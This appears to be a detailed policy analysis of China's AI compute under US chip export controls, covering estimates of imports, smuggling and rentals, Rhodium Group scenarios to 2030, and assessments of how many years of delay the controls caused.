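The range for the total is probably too wide, because its ends are the sums of the four low and four high figures, and all four estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the 90 per cent range would be roughly 2.2 to 4 million. But the ranges for smuggling and rentals depend on many assumptions, and ChinaTalk claims only to be right within an order of magnitude. It also did not subtract chips that have worn out.

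A second ChinaTalk article estimated the total from the compute that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. The two authors compared results only after finishing, and both had arrived at the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s. A reader pointed out another check, a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million PFLOP/s at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the figure is for 16-bit numbers, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts without rentals, but only about 800,000 if it is for 8-bit numbers.

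### Legal imports before the H200

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable of the four, because Nvidia and its rival AMD are public companies that report their sales. About three-quarters of the legally imported chips, around 1.5 million, were H20s, but they provided less than half of the compute. The 116,000 H800s that Nvidia sold in the year before the 2023 rules were faster, and provided more than half as much compute as all the H20s.

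This comparison undervalues the H20, which has about 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed but high memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for inference. If each H20 counted as one H100, China's total would rise from 2.8 million to 4.1 million, although a fair comparison would also have to recount American chips by memory bandwidth. Heim complained in RAND's commentary that US officials took months to stop sales of chips suited to inference, despite warnings.

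### The TSMC dies inside Huawei's chips

Some of the compute that ChinaTalk classes as homegrown came from Taiwan. Its count includes about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 Ascend 910Cs, which together have about as much computing power as 700,000 H100s. These chips contain about 1.9 million dies, one in each 910B and two in each 910C.

Heim estimates that Huawei obtained about a million TSMC-made dies through a shell company, while AI Frontiers puts the number at more than 2 million. By Heim's estimate, TSMC supplied just over half of the dies in the Huawei chips counted, and those TSMC dies are equivalent to about 370,000 H100s. AI Frontiers' number of dies would be enough for all the Huawei chips counted.

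The table already counts the dies as part of Huawei's chips, so adding them as a fifth source would count them twice. Excluding them, Chinese factories supplied between 7 and 19 per cent of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Even this may be too high, since some smaller Chinese designers, such as Biren, also used TSMC.

### Smuggled chips

For 2024, ChinaTalk took its figure from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which gave a median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips and a 90 per cent range of 17,500 to 780,000.

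ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 was 312,000 H100-equivalents. It came from a simulation run 200,000 times, each time drawing a value for every uncertain input from an assumed range. The median had been 240,000, but rose by 30 per cent after news of prosecutors' allegations about a single $2.6 billion scheme. Nobody knows how many similar cases remain undiscovered.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of the group's research, gives a higher median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The two ranges overlap almost entirely. Epoch AI says its median would be about a third of China's total compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. ChinaTalk's total would be almost exactly the same if it used Epoch AI's smuggling figure and left out rentals, so the two sources seem to disagree mainly about smuggling.

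Trade statistics provide some independent evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

The amounts may have been larger in 2026. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, found at least $11 billion of suspicious trade that year. The shipments averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, far more than an ordinary server costs. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, $11 billion would buy 220,000 chips. That would be 220,000 H100-equivalents if the chips were H100s or H200s, and about 550,000 if they were B200s. This is only a rough guide, because the trade category also includes ordinary servers and countries' import and export records never match exactly.

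Nanos and colleagues also say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Nvidia's GB200 racks use about 2 kilowatts per chip, so 1.5 gigawatts could run about 750,000 of them, or 1.9 million H100-equivalents. If the chips were all H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each (an assumed figure that includes the rest of the server), the total would be 1.1 million. Both totals are well above Epoch AI's median, but they also cover most of an additional year. The claim is hard to check because Nanos and colleagues reserve much of their data for paying subscribers.

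### Compute rented abroad

Rentals are the largest and least certain item in ChinaTalk's count. The estimate starts with known data centres, especially a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that Oracle runs for ByteDance, TikTok's owner. ChinaTalk then adds projects by Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia and estimates for other regions, and applies a multiplier to account for unidentified data centres. ChinaTalk asked the four biggest American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would answer.

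ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report citing the *South China Morning Post*, also puts rented compute at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. It reports a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027, which equals ChinaTalk's total for all sources.

That forecast now looks too high, since it came out in October, before the US restricted rentals in November. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. Reportedly, data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects.

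ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies could use rented compute for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This objection is unconvincing because the engineers can be on another continent, as long as the chips in a training run are close to each other. A reader of the article suggested that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle.

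### What became of the H200

The decision to license the H200 could have changed all of these totals. A forecast on the website The Substrate put H200 imports at 60 per cent of the compute China would add in 2026.

American licences allowed imports on nearly that scale. The US had approved sales to ten Chinese firms, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) gives a limit of 100,000 chips each for ByteDance and Tencent. If all ten firms had the same limit, they could have bought a million H200s, each about as fast as an H100 in arithmetic. Huawei should produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, so the H200s would have supplied 53 per cent of the combined computing power.

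Very few H200s reached China. *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department's Jeffrey Kessler told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far". *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) adds that this included Hong Kong. By early November, several major internet companies had received about 10,000 each. If "several" means five, they had 50,000 H200s, or about 5 per cent of the combined total for H200s and Huawei's chips. For H200s to make up 60 per cent of the combined total, China would have needed 1.3 million of them, even if Huawei's chips were the only others it added.

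The main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wanted companies to use domestic chips, especially for inference. In July it was reportedly considering approving fewer than 200,000 H200s in total. Regulators told companies they could ship the chips to Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland's customs border. AsiaOne reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage there in November. Counting these chips, although they were not in use, would raise the H200's share to 42 per cent, still short of the forecast.

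The figure of 600,000 is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia recorded $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales in the quarter to 25 October, which is fewer than 100,000 chips at an assumed $25,000 each. If Kessler was right in July, nearly all of the stockpile must have arrived later, mostly in that quarter. Either most of the chips reached Hong Kong through sales that Nvidia didn't record as licensed exports to China, or the figure from the two anonymous sources is much too high.

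Chinese firms clearly wanted more chips than they were getting. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

Licensed imports will probably add little soon. Nvidia assumes no revenue from data-centre computing in China in its forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that the rules allow. If each were a tenth as fast as an H100 (an invented figure), the order would add 300,000 H100-equivalents, about six times the computing power of the H200s that had reached the mainland. But the cards may not all arrive, since orders for the H200 led to few deliveries.

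### National shares and the largest data centres

Analysts can also estimate where the world's chips have ended up, without estimating each source separately. Using customs records and data on domestic production, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the United States had received 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022, roughly seven times China's share of about 10 per cent, which includes chips that China made itself.

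Those shares are for chips inside each country, so a chip that ByteDance rents in Malaysia counts as Malaysian. In ChinaTalk's count, rented compute is 56 per cent as large as the compute inside China. Adding the same proportion to Epoch AI's figure would raise China's share to almost 16 per cent and reduce the gap to less than fivefold. But American companies also own chips abroad. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so America's share by ownership must be higher than that. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at about nine to one.

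The gap looks larger between single sites. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which uses Ascend chips, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. This 14-fold gap is twice the national one. The size of the largest sites matters most for training.

The best Chinese and American training runs can differ in size by less than the 14-fold gap between the two sites, because Chinese companies can use large clusters abroad and an American company may use only part of its biggest site for a single model. Heim argues that export controls can hold back a whole industry more easily than they can stop individual training runs. A country with a tenth of the compute can still concentrate enough of it on one model to compete, but it will have less left for experiments and for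 serving customers.

### Rhodium Group's scenarios to 2030

The research firm Rhodium Group published the most recent forecast, *Recursive Self-Denial*, on 2 December 2026. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute Chinese firms can use, at home or abroad, under two US policies.

In the transactional scenario, President Trump makes deals with China and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the big US cloud providers. The gap peaks at sevenfold in 2027. By 2030 it falls to threefold if China succeeds in expanding its own chip production, and to fivefold if it doesn't.

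In the enforcement scenario, the US restricts remote access, cracks down on smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The gap in 2027 is then 12-fold instead of sixfold. By 2030 it grows to 17-fold if China's chip production expands slowly, but falls to fivefold if production expands quickly.

The gap in 2027 is larger under the transactional policy (sevenfold) than without strict enforcement (sixfold), probably because the transactional policy would tighten some controls as well as relax others. Rhodium Group considers closing the routes for smuggling and unregulated rentals a prerequisite for either policy, so Chinese firms would lose some compute before the new deals replaced it.

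Chinese production matters much more under strict enforcement, when Chinese firms have few other sources of computing power. Under strict enforcement, the gap in 2030 is fivefold if China's factories do very well and 17-fold if they do badly. Under the transactional policy, it is threefold if they do very well and fivefold if they do badly.

Comparing compute in the United States with compute available to Chinese firms can also count the same chips on both sides, for example when a Chinese company rents chips in Texas. This matters most in the transactional scenario, in which Chinese customers rent from American cloud companies, though some of that compute would be in those companies' data centres abroad and so would not be counted twice.

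Rhodium Group thinks a policy between the two is most likely, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence in the White House will keep the US from committing to either. Enforcement has become stricter since the scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List on 23 November.

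### From ratios to years

A sevenfold gap is a lag of 2.8 years if American compute doubles every year, but 1.4 years if it grows 4.2-fold a year. The current growth rate seems to be between these two rates.

ChinaTalk cites an Epoch AI estimate that the leading chip designers had produced 20 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia alone should add about 23 million in 2026. If the 20 million covers production through the end of 2025, the world's installed base will grow at least 2.15-fold in 2026. If Google's chips add a third to Nvidia's output, as McGuire estimated for 2025, growth will be about 2.5-fold. These figures are for the whole world, but most of the chips go to the United States.

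Nvidia's data-centre revenue suggests a similar rate. The company reported $107.6 billion for the quarter ending in October 2026, 2.1 times as much as a year earlier. If yearly sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, the installed base eventually grows at the same rate. Revenue probably understates the growth in compute, because newer chips tend to provide more computing power per dollar.

At 2.5-fold growth, a sevenfold gap is a lag of 2.1 years. The table converts Rhodium Group's other figures in the same way.

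| Scenario | Gap | Lag if US compute doubles yearly | Lag at 2.5-fold growth | Lag at 4.2-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional, 2027 | 7-fold | 2.8 years | 2.1 years | 1.4 years |
| Transactional, 2030, weak Chinese production | 5-fold | 2.3 years | 1.8 years | 1.1 years |
| Transactional, 2030, strong Chinese production | 3-fold | 1.6 years | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| Enforcement, 2027 | 12-fold | 3.6 years | 2.7 years | 1.7 years |
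| Enforcement, 2030, weak Chinese production | 17-fold | 4.1 years | 3.1 years | 2.0 years |
| Enforcement, 2030, strong Chinese production | 5-fold | 2.3 years | 1.8 years | 1.1 years |

Strict enforcement doubles the gap in 2027, which adds one doubling time to the lag. At 2.5-fold growth, that is about nine months.

The lags in the middle column may be slightly too long for today, because the installed base probably grew faster in 2025 than in 2026. Nvidia's output grew about 3.2-fold a year from 2024 to 2026, and at that rate a sevenfold gap would mean a lag of only 1.7 years. The figures for 2030 could be too high or too low, since nobody knows how fast American compute will be growing by then.

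China's compute is growing more slowly than the world's in 2026. Huawei's output and the H200s in the mainland add about 930,000 H100-equivalents to ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million. Other Chinese companies' chips might add 300,000, and smuggling another 220,000 to 550,000. If rented compute stays at about 1 million, the total will grow by 50 to 60 per cent, to between 4.2 and 4.6 million, by the end of the year. Installing all 600,000 H200s reported in Hong Kong would raise the increase to between 70 and 85 per cent, still well below the world's growth. This fits Rhodium Group's expectation that the gap won't peak until 2027.

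If the gap kept shrinking after 2030 at its average rate from 2027 to 2030, Chinese firms would catch up in about 2034 under the transactional policy if domestic production were strong, and in about 2044 if it were weak. Under strict enforcement, they would catch up in 2035 or 2036 if production were strong, and never if it were weak. Rhodium Group doesn't make these projections, and China would find it hard to sustain such rapid relative growth for so long.

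## How much of the lag the controls caused

Chinese firms' total compute is roughly two years behind America's, and SMIC's manufacturing process is five or six years behind TSMC's. How much of either lag the controls caused depends on how far behind China would have been without them, which nobody can observe.

No research organisation seems to have published an estimate of the delay in years. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) notes that the debate has moved from whether the controls can contain China to how long they can delay its catching up, but most of the argument is still about whether they slow China, not by how much. Fedasiuk and Torres write in *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (2026) that the controls have slowed China's chip industry, and that older machines are helping it to narrow the gap. Wessner thinks that controls can delay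 China but can't secure lasting American leadership (*Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, 2026). Even today's lag is uncertain. ChinaTalk argues that without a credible count of China's compute, judgements about the controls rest on "hunches".

Several methods can still give a rough estimate of the delay. The estimates range from a few months to more than five years, depending mainly on what China is assumed to have lost because of the controls.

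### The case for a large delay

The fullest arguments that the controls caused a large delay are Allen's December 2025 Senate testimony and Chris Miller's July 2025 analysis for AI Frontiers.

Miller and Allen both start with the EUV machine that SMIC ordered in April 2018. Without the controls, Miller expects SMIC would have received it in 2019 and then bought many more, with the Chinese government paying for much of the expansion. SMIC would probably have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, well ahead of Samsung and Intel. Better machines would also have helped CXMT make high-bandwidth memory, a shortage of which now limits Huawei's output. Allen goes further and thinks parity with the world's leaders would have been possible.

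Allen also argues that the controls stopped Huawei when its prospects were good. The Communist Party's Central Office had ordered government agencies and many state-owned companies to stop using foreign technology within three years. Huawei had competitive chips and a guaranteed market, but in 2020 it lost the foundry that made the chips.

Third, Allen thinks it "possible, perhaps even likely" that China would have built the first data centre cluster of a million AI chips if the US had not blocked chip exports. The largest cluster in the world in March 2025 had a little over 200,000 chips.

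Chinese executives say they lack chips. In May 2025, Wang Qi, a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business, called the shortage of computing resources "the most severe problem". DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said money had never been the problem. Liang was buying AI chips long before the controls. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, his hedge fund had 100 of them in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019, and later spent roughly $180 million on two data centres.

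These remarks are good evidence that the controls hurt, but they don't show how much. American companies also complain about chip shortages. Miller mentions media reports that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips may be unused, partly because state-owned firms have run their data centres badly. If that is even half true, the controls did not cause all of China's compute problem.

The claim about SMIC depends on how well a chipmaker can use EUV machines. Samsung and Intel could buy as many as they could afford, and both still struggled to keep up with TSMC.

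### SMIC before and after the controls

As a rough baseline, SMIC began volume production of 14 nm chips in late 2019, about four years after TSMC started making the equivalent 16 nm chips in 2015. The controls can't explain that gap. The Dutch had withheld the EUV machine by then, but 14 nm chips don't need one. SMIC went on the Entity List only in December 2020, according to *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, an earlier CSIS paper by Allen. The listing barred it from buying items needed specifically for 10 nm and below.

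If SMIC would have stayed four years behind TSMC without the controls, then the controls caused any lag beyond four years. The last two rows of the table use the scenarios from the discussion of lithography machines, in which SMIC either reaches the density of TSMC's N5 with DUV machines in 2028 or has to wait until 2037 for Chinese EUV machines.

| Date | SMIC's process | TSMC's equivalent | Lag | Delay, if the lag would have stayed at 4 years |
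|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 | 14 nm | 16 nm, 2015 | about 4 years | – |
| August 2023 | N+2 | N7, April 2018 | 5.3 years | 1.3 years |
| Late 2025 | N+3 | N6, 2020 | 5 to 6 years | 1 to 2 years |
| 2028 (hypothetical) | N5's density, using DUV | N5, 2020 | 8 years | 4 years |
| 2037 (hypothetical) | N5's density, using Chinese EUV | N5, 2020 | 17 years | 13 years |

So far, the controls have added only one or two years to the lag. About four of the five years that ITIF estimated in 2024 would have existed without them.

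This is a much smaller effect than Allen and Miller describe, but the comparison covers a period when EUV mattered little, since TSMC also reached 7 nm without it. TSMC got from 16 nm to 7 nm in under three years, and SMIC took a little under four. The lack of EUV should slow SMIC much more from 5 nm onwards, which is why the delay in the table keeps growing.

The four-year lag is also only one data point, and without controls it could have shrunk or grown. SMIC might have narrowed it with EUV machines and foreign engineers. Before October 2022, foreign toolmakers helped Chinese customers plan factories and solve production problems, and industry sources told Allen that this sometimes included contract research on advanced processes. But each new process is harder and more expensive than the last, so SMIC might have fallen further behind even with every machine it wanted.

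The table also leaves out the quantity and cost of SMIC's chips, which probably matter more for AI than the dates do.

### Why Huawei's lag gives a different answer

The same before-and-after comparison gives a much larger delay for Huawei, which was hardly behind before the controls. It launched a 7 nm phone processor in August 2018, within weeks of Apple, and had a 7 nm AI chip the year before Nvidia did. But its Ascend 910C of 2024 was still a 7 nm chip, four years after Nvidia's last 7 nm AI chip. Measured by process node, Huawei went from slightly ahead to four years behind, so the delay is at least as long as the whole lag.

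Huawei could be level with Nvidia while SMIC was four years behind TSMC because TSMC made Huawei's best chips. The rule of May 2020 left Huawei dependent on Chinese factories, so SMIC's existing four-year lag then held Huawei back too. The estimated delay from the controls is therefore a year or two for Chinese chipmaking but four years or more for Chinese chip designers.

Biren's TSMC-made BR100, which matched the H100's peak speed on paper, supports the same conclusion. But peak speed and process node overstate how competitive Chinese designs were. Nvidia's A100 overtook Huawei's first Ascend within about a year, before the loss of TSMC could have affected any new design. Nvidia was also more than a decade ahead in software. Without the controls, Huawei would probably still have been somewhat behind in practice, so four years overstates how much they delayed useful performance.

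Weak enforcement shortened the lag. McGuire estimates that TSMC made nearly three million dies for Huawei despite the cut-off, well above Heim's estimate. If the cut-off had held, Huawei would have sold far fewer AI chips in 2024 and 2025.

### A baseline for total compute

Total compute needs a different baseline because Chinese firms can buy chips that neither SMIC nor Huawei could make. One useful figure is China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, which McGuire puts at 20 to 25 per cent.

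Epoch AI's shares of the compute added since 2022, 72 per cent for the United States and about 10 per cent for China, give a 7.2-fold gap. Suppose that without controls China had received 20 to 25 per cent, and that every other country's share had shrunk in proportion. The American share would have been 60 to 64 per cent and the gap between 2.4-fold and 3.2-fold. If American compute grows 2.5-fold a year:

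lag today = ln 7.2 / ln 2.5 = 2.2 years

lag without controls = ln 2.4 / ln 2.5 to ln 3.2 / ln 2.5 = 1.0 to 1.3 years

The delay is the difference, 0.9 to 1.2 years, or about half of the lag. If the compute that Chinese firms rent abroad counted as theirs, the gap today would be about 4.6-fold and the delay five to nine months.

This baseline could easily be wrong. Nvidia's revenue included gaming cards, and the share dates from before American companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, which Chinese companies might not have matched. But without the controls, Huawei would have been selling chips made by TSMC alongside Nvidia's, which could have pushed China's share above 25 per cent. If Allen is right that China might have built the first million-chip cluster, the gap without the controls could have been close to zero, and the delay they caused would be the full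 2.2 years.

### McGuire's H200 calculation in reverse

McGuire's estimate is the closest to a published figure for the delay. In December 2025 he estimated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it "at least a two-to-three-year boost" in the compute it could legally acquire at home. By the same reasoning, withholding those chips would set China back by as much.

His inputs show where the number comes from. In his high case, Huawei makes a million 910Cs and a million 950s in 2026, which together have the processing power of about 1.3 million H200s. Three million imported H200s would raise that to 4.3 million, an increase of about 3.4-fold. The high case has Huawei's output growing 1.6-fold from 2026 to 2027. If it kept growing at that rate, Huawei would need this long to reach the same total alone:

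ln 3.4 / ln 1.6 = 2.6 years

This estimate converts the boost from three million chips into years using the slow growth of Chinese production. A lag is calculated from the leader's faster growth, so the same chips amount to a much shorter time.

| What the H200s are added to | Increase | Growth rate used | Equivalent in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's 2026 output | 3.4-fold | Huawei's output, 1.6-fold a year | 2.6 |
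| Huawei's 2026 output | 3.4-fold | Nvidia's output, 3.2-fold a year | 1.0 |
| All compute Chinese firms could use at the end of 2026 | 1.7-fold | US compute, 2.5-fold a year | 0.6 |

All three rows are correct, but they measure different things. McGuire's measures how long China would need to replace the imports with its own chips. The last row, about seven months, is closest to what most people mean by the effect on the AI race.

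McGuire also had to assume that Chinese companies would buy three million H200s. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, the chips would cost $75 billion, not counting buildings and electricity. Allen cites a forecast that five American companies would spend more than $450 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, and McGuire notes that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much as their Chinese rivals. That ratio implies a total Chinese budget of about $64 billion, less than the cost of the chips alone. McGuire argues that Chinese companies spend so little because they can't get chips. IFP's *The H20 Problem* offers some support for this. It describes orders from three Chinese firms for over 1.3 million H20s, worth more than $16 billion, though $75 billion in a year is a much bigger commitment.

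The other assumption was that Beijing would let the chips in. McGuire thought Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. The US then approved a chip with more than six times the H20's processing power, but China still kept most of them out. Perhaps 50,000 had reached the mainland by early November 2026.

For most of 2026, then, American rules were not the main reason H200s stayed out of China, so it would be wrong to count the chips' absence as a delay caused by the US ban. Beijing may have refused the chips because it had learned from earlier controls not to rely on American suppliers. In that case the controls would still be responsible, but through a decision that China could have made differently.

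McGuire's calculation also leaves out smuggled and rented chips. A company that could buy H200s legally would have less reason to smuggle or rent them, so three million legal imports would probably have raised the total by less than three million.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Critics of the controls argue that the delay is temporary, or even negative, because the controls pushed China to build its own industry faster. This argument depends on how much faster China's compute grows as a result. Suppose, using invented figures, that the controls halved China's compute but raised its yearly growth from 1.5-fold to 1.8-fold. China would make up the loss in ln 2 / ln(1.8/1.5), or 3.8 years, and after that it would have more compute than if the US had done nothing. If growth rose only to 1.55-fold, making up the loss would take 21 years. Nearly everyone agrees that the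 controls made China try harder, but they disagree about how much this sped up its growth.

There is good evidence of extra effort to replace American technology. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* argues that the controls aligned Chinese companies and officials behind this goal, to which they had previously been less committed. Allen gives the example of the memory maker YMTC, which in 2019 set more than 800 people, including suppliers' staff, to work full-time on removing American technology from its production. No significant US controls applied to YMTC at the time, but it had seen the US cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, from American chips in 2018.

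Evidence of results is harder to interpret. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a TrendForce projection that domestic companies will have 50 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2026. But that share can rise because foreign chips leave the market, even if domestic production grows no faster. The paper also cites China's capacity to make older types of chips, which grew four times as fast as world demand from 2014 to 2025. But that growth started years before the controls, which largely don't restrict that part of the industry.

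The newest figures come from the investment bank Morgan Stanley, and Hale (2026) reported them in September 2026 in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*. According to a report by the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал, *Санкції США мали неочікувано корисний ефект для Китаю, показують дані Morgan Stanley* (2026), the bank examined 229 companies that listed on Shanghai's STAR Market between 2022 and 2026. Companies working to remove a dependence on foreign suppliers made up fewer than one in ten new listings in 2022 and nearly one in five in 2026, when almost all of them were in semiconductors. The share contributing to technological self-sufficiency more broadly rose from 41 to about 60 per cent.

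This shows a large change in where Chinese investors and entrepreneurs are putting their effort. It doesn't show that the companies' products work, or that the companies would not have been founded without the controls. A company listing in 2026 may have started long before the 2022 rules. 24 Канал reports that China would no longer need American hardware even if the US lifted every restriction. But in October, sellers were asking Chinese buyers for three times the previous year's price for H200 servers, which may mean that those buyers still needed American hardware.

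Two other pieces of evidence are about adaptation rather than chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) tracks how often developers copied open-source language-model projects on GitHub to modify them. Around major US policy events, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project among Chinese developers and 0.012 among Americans. Chinese research also shifted towards methods that need less compute after the 2022 controls. Jin and colleagues present this shift as an association, not as proof that the controls caused it. If the controls did cause it, they made the compute gap matter less without changing its size.

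Critics also point to history. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a review of historical studies that found no "substantial evidence" that Cold War export controls had much effect on Soviet technology. Historians face the same difficulty, since they can't observe a Soviet Union with free access to Western computers.

### Allen's reply: solar cells, electric cars and the 2015 targets

Allen replies that China catches up quickly in many industries that have no controls. The US never restricted the machines that make solar cells, and China now dominates the production of both the cells and the machines. The Chinese company Naura is a leading domestic supplier of equipment for both solar cells and chips, but chip equipment is far more complex, and China is still behind in it.

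Electric cars are a similar case. Tesla began a major push to manufacture in China in late 2018 and trained its local suppliers. Its Shanghai factory now gets more than 95 per cent of its parts from within China, and the suppliers also sell to Tesla's Chinese competitors. Allen argues that selling to China, or manufacturing there, can build up a rival just as a ban can. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* similarly says that American semiconductor sales before 2018 helped China develop some competitive capabilities.

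Allen also cites a September 2024 review by the research firm Bernstein, which compared China's progress with the goals of the 2015 plan "Made in China 2025". It found that China would probably beat its targets for chip design and manufacturing, but might miss those for chipmaking equipment and materials. Allen concludes that progress depended mostly on how difficult each technology was, and that China did not advance fastest where the controls were strictest.

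The plan's dates allow a more direct test of whether the controls sped up China's work on lithography machines. According to CSIS, the 2015 roadmap called for China to produce its own immersion DUV machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. Production of the immersion machines reportedly began only in 2026, and people close to the EUV project don't expect its prototype to make working chips until about 2030. China is thus a little behind a schedule it set three years before the controls began, which suggests that they did not greatly accelerate the work. But the schedule may have been too ambitious, and without the controls China might have missed it by more.

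Research spending followed a similar pattern. CSIS found that it grew very quickly from 2015 at the eight largest listed Chinese makers of chip equipment, but that growth slowed somewhat after 2021. The paper suggests that the 2022 rules may have cut these companies off from foreign parts and advice, or that Chinese chipmakers may have bought so many foreign machines ahead of new rules that they temporarily needed fewer domestic ones. The data don't cover Huawei's equipment subsidiaries or SMEE, which may be doing some of the most important work.

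Solar cells and electric cars show that China can catch up without being provoked, but not that provocation has no effect. Allen says only that people shouldn't draw conclusions from a few anecdotes. His strongest argument is that Beijing was committed to self-sufficiency well before the controls and would stay committed if they ended. That limits how much the controls could have increased the effort, though the YMTC example suggests they increased it somewhat.

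### Chips at once, tools over years

Much of the disagreement comes from treating the controls as one policy, although chip bans act within months and tool bans over years.

In *Throwing sand in the chips*, European Commission researchers Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) measured how the controls affected exports of chips and chipmaking tools to China. They used monthly trade data from January 2017 to August 2024 to compare products the US had restricted with ones it hadn't, before and after each of four rounds of controls. The controls reduced US chip exports to China by 21 per cent. US exports of chipmaking tools to China did not change significantly, while other countries' exports of these tools to China rose by 66 per cent, or about $11.5 billion a year. The increase was 139 per cent for the European Union and 65 per cent for Japan.

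In the short run, the tool controls were followed by a large increase in China's stock of foreign machines, as Chinese chipmakers saw that more rules were coming and bought early. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and another toolmaker, ASM, said their Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought, so many of the machines were probably still uninstalled. The trade categories are also too broad to show the quality of the machines. Allen argues that the controls shifted China's purchases towards less advanced ones, so the additional billions went towards capacity for older chips as well as 7 nm ones.

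The delay from the tool controls grows with each new process generation, because each is harder to make without EUV than the last. Stockpiled machines also wear out and need spare parts. A study of the controls' effects through 2024 would have found almost no delay, while one through 2030 might find a delay of several years.

In 2025, a single decision to allow or block exports of finished chips could make a bigger difference to China's compute than Huawei could make in a year of work on its factories. Chinese firms had 1.3 million H20s on order that year, which would have more than doubled the number of H20s in China. Chip controls may also matter more over time. Heim notes in a RAND commentary that the largest training runs grew from two chips in 2012 to hundreds of thousands in 2025. If that continues, a country with limited total compute will find it harder to set aside enough for even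 one competitive model.

The two delays can't be added, because each kind of control makes the other more effective. If Chinese firms could buy all the Nvidia chips they wanted, SMIC's lack of EUV would hardly reduce the compute available to Chinese AI developers. And if SMIC had become the world's second-largest advanced chipmaker, as Miller imagines, Huawei could have filled much of the gap left by a ban on Nvidia's chips. Removing either control alone might therefore eliminate most of the delay in compute, so an analyst who tested them one at a time could credit each with nearly all of it.

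## What officials and executives have said since 2022, and how it held up

The public debate about the controls relies more on remarks by officials and executives than on analysts' calculations. In early 2023, people in the industry expected China to fall decades behind. By mid-2025 the White House was saying China was one to two years behind, and that September Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it was "nanoseconds" behind. Throughout that time, SMIC's best process was at least four years behind TSMC's. The figures fell mainly because later speakers were talking about different things or earlier ones had expected too much of the controls.

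### An aim without a number

On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first chip controls on the whole of China, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the US had previously tried to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" in key technologies. In advanced chips, he said, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

Sullivan was setting a goal rather than estimating a lag, and he gave no figure to check. The manufacturing lead did grow, from about four years in mid-2022 to five or six in late 2025. It probably could have been larger, because Huawei illegally obtained TSMC dies and Chinese chipmakers stockpiled DUV machines.

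### "Decades behind"

The most pessimistic forecasts for China came in early 2023, just after the US agreement with Japan and the Netherlands on chipmaking tools. According to Liu's *Why Chinese AI and semiconductors could fall decades behind*, an industry consultant thought China would need at least 20 years to regain lost ground without foreign technology. Leslie Wu, a Taiwanese consultant and an executive at Jinhong Gas, said the door to non-US equipment "has been officially shut".

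China could still buy chipmaking tools from Europe and Japan, which sold it far more of them after the controls than before. About seven months after the forecast, Huawei was selling a phone with a 7 nm chip made on ASML's machines.

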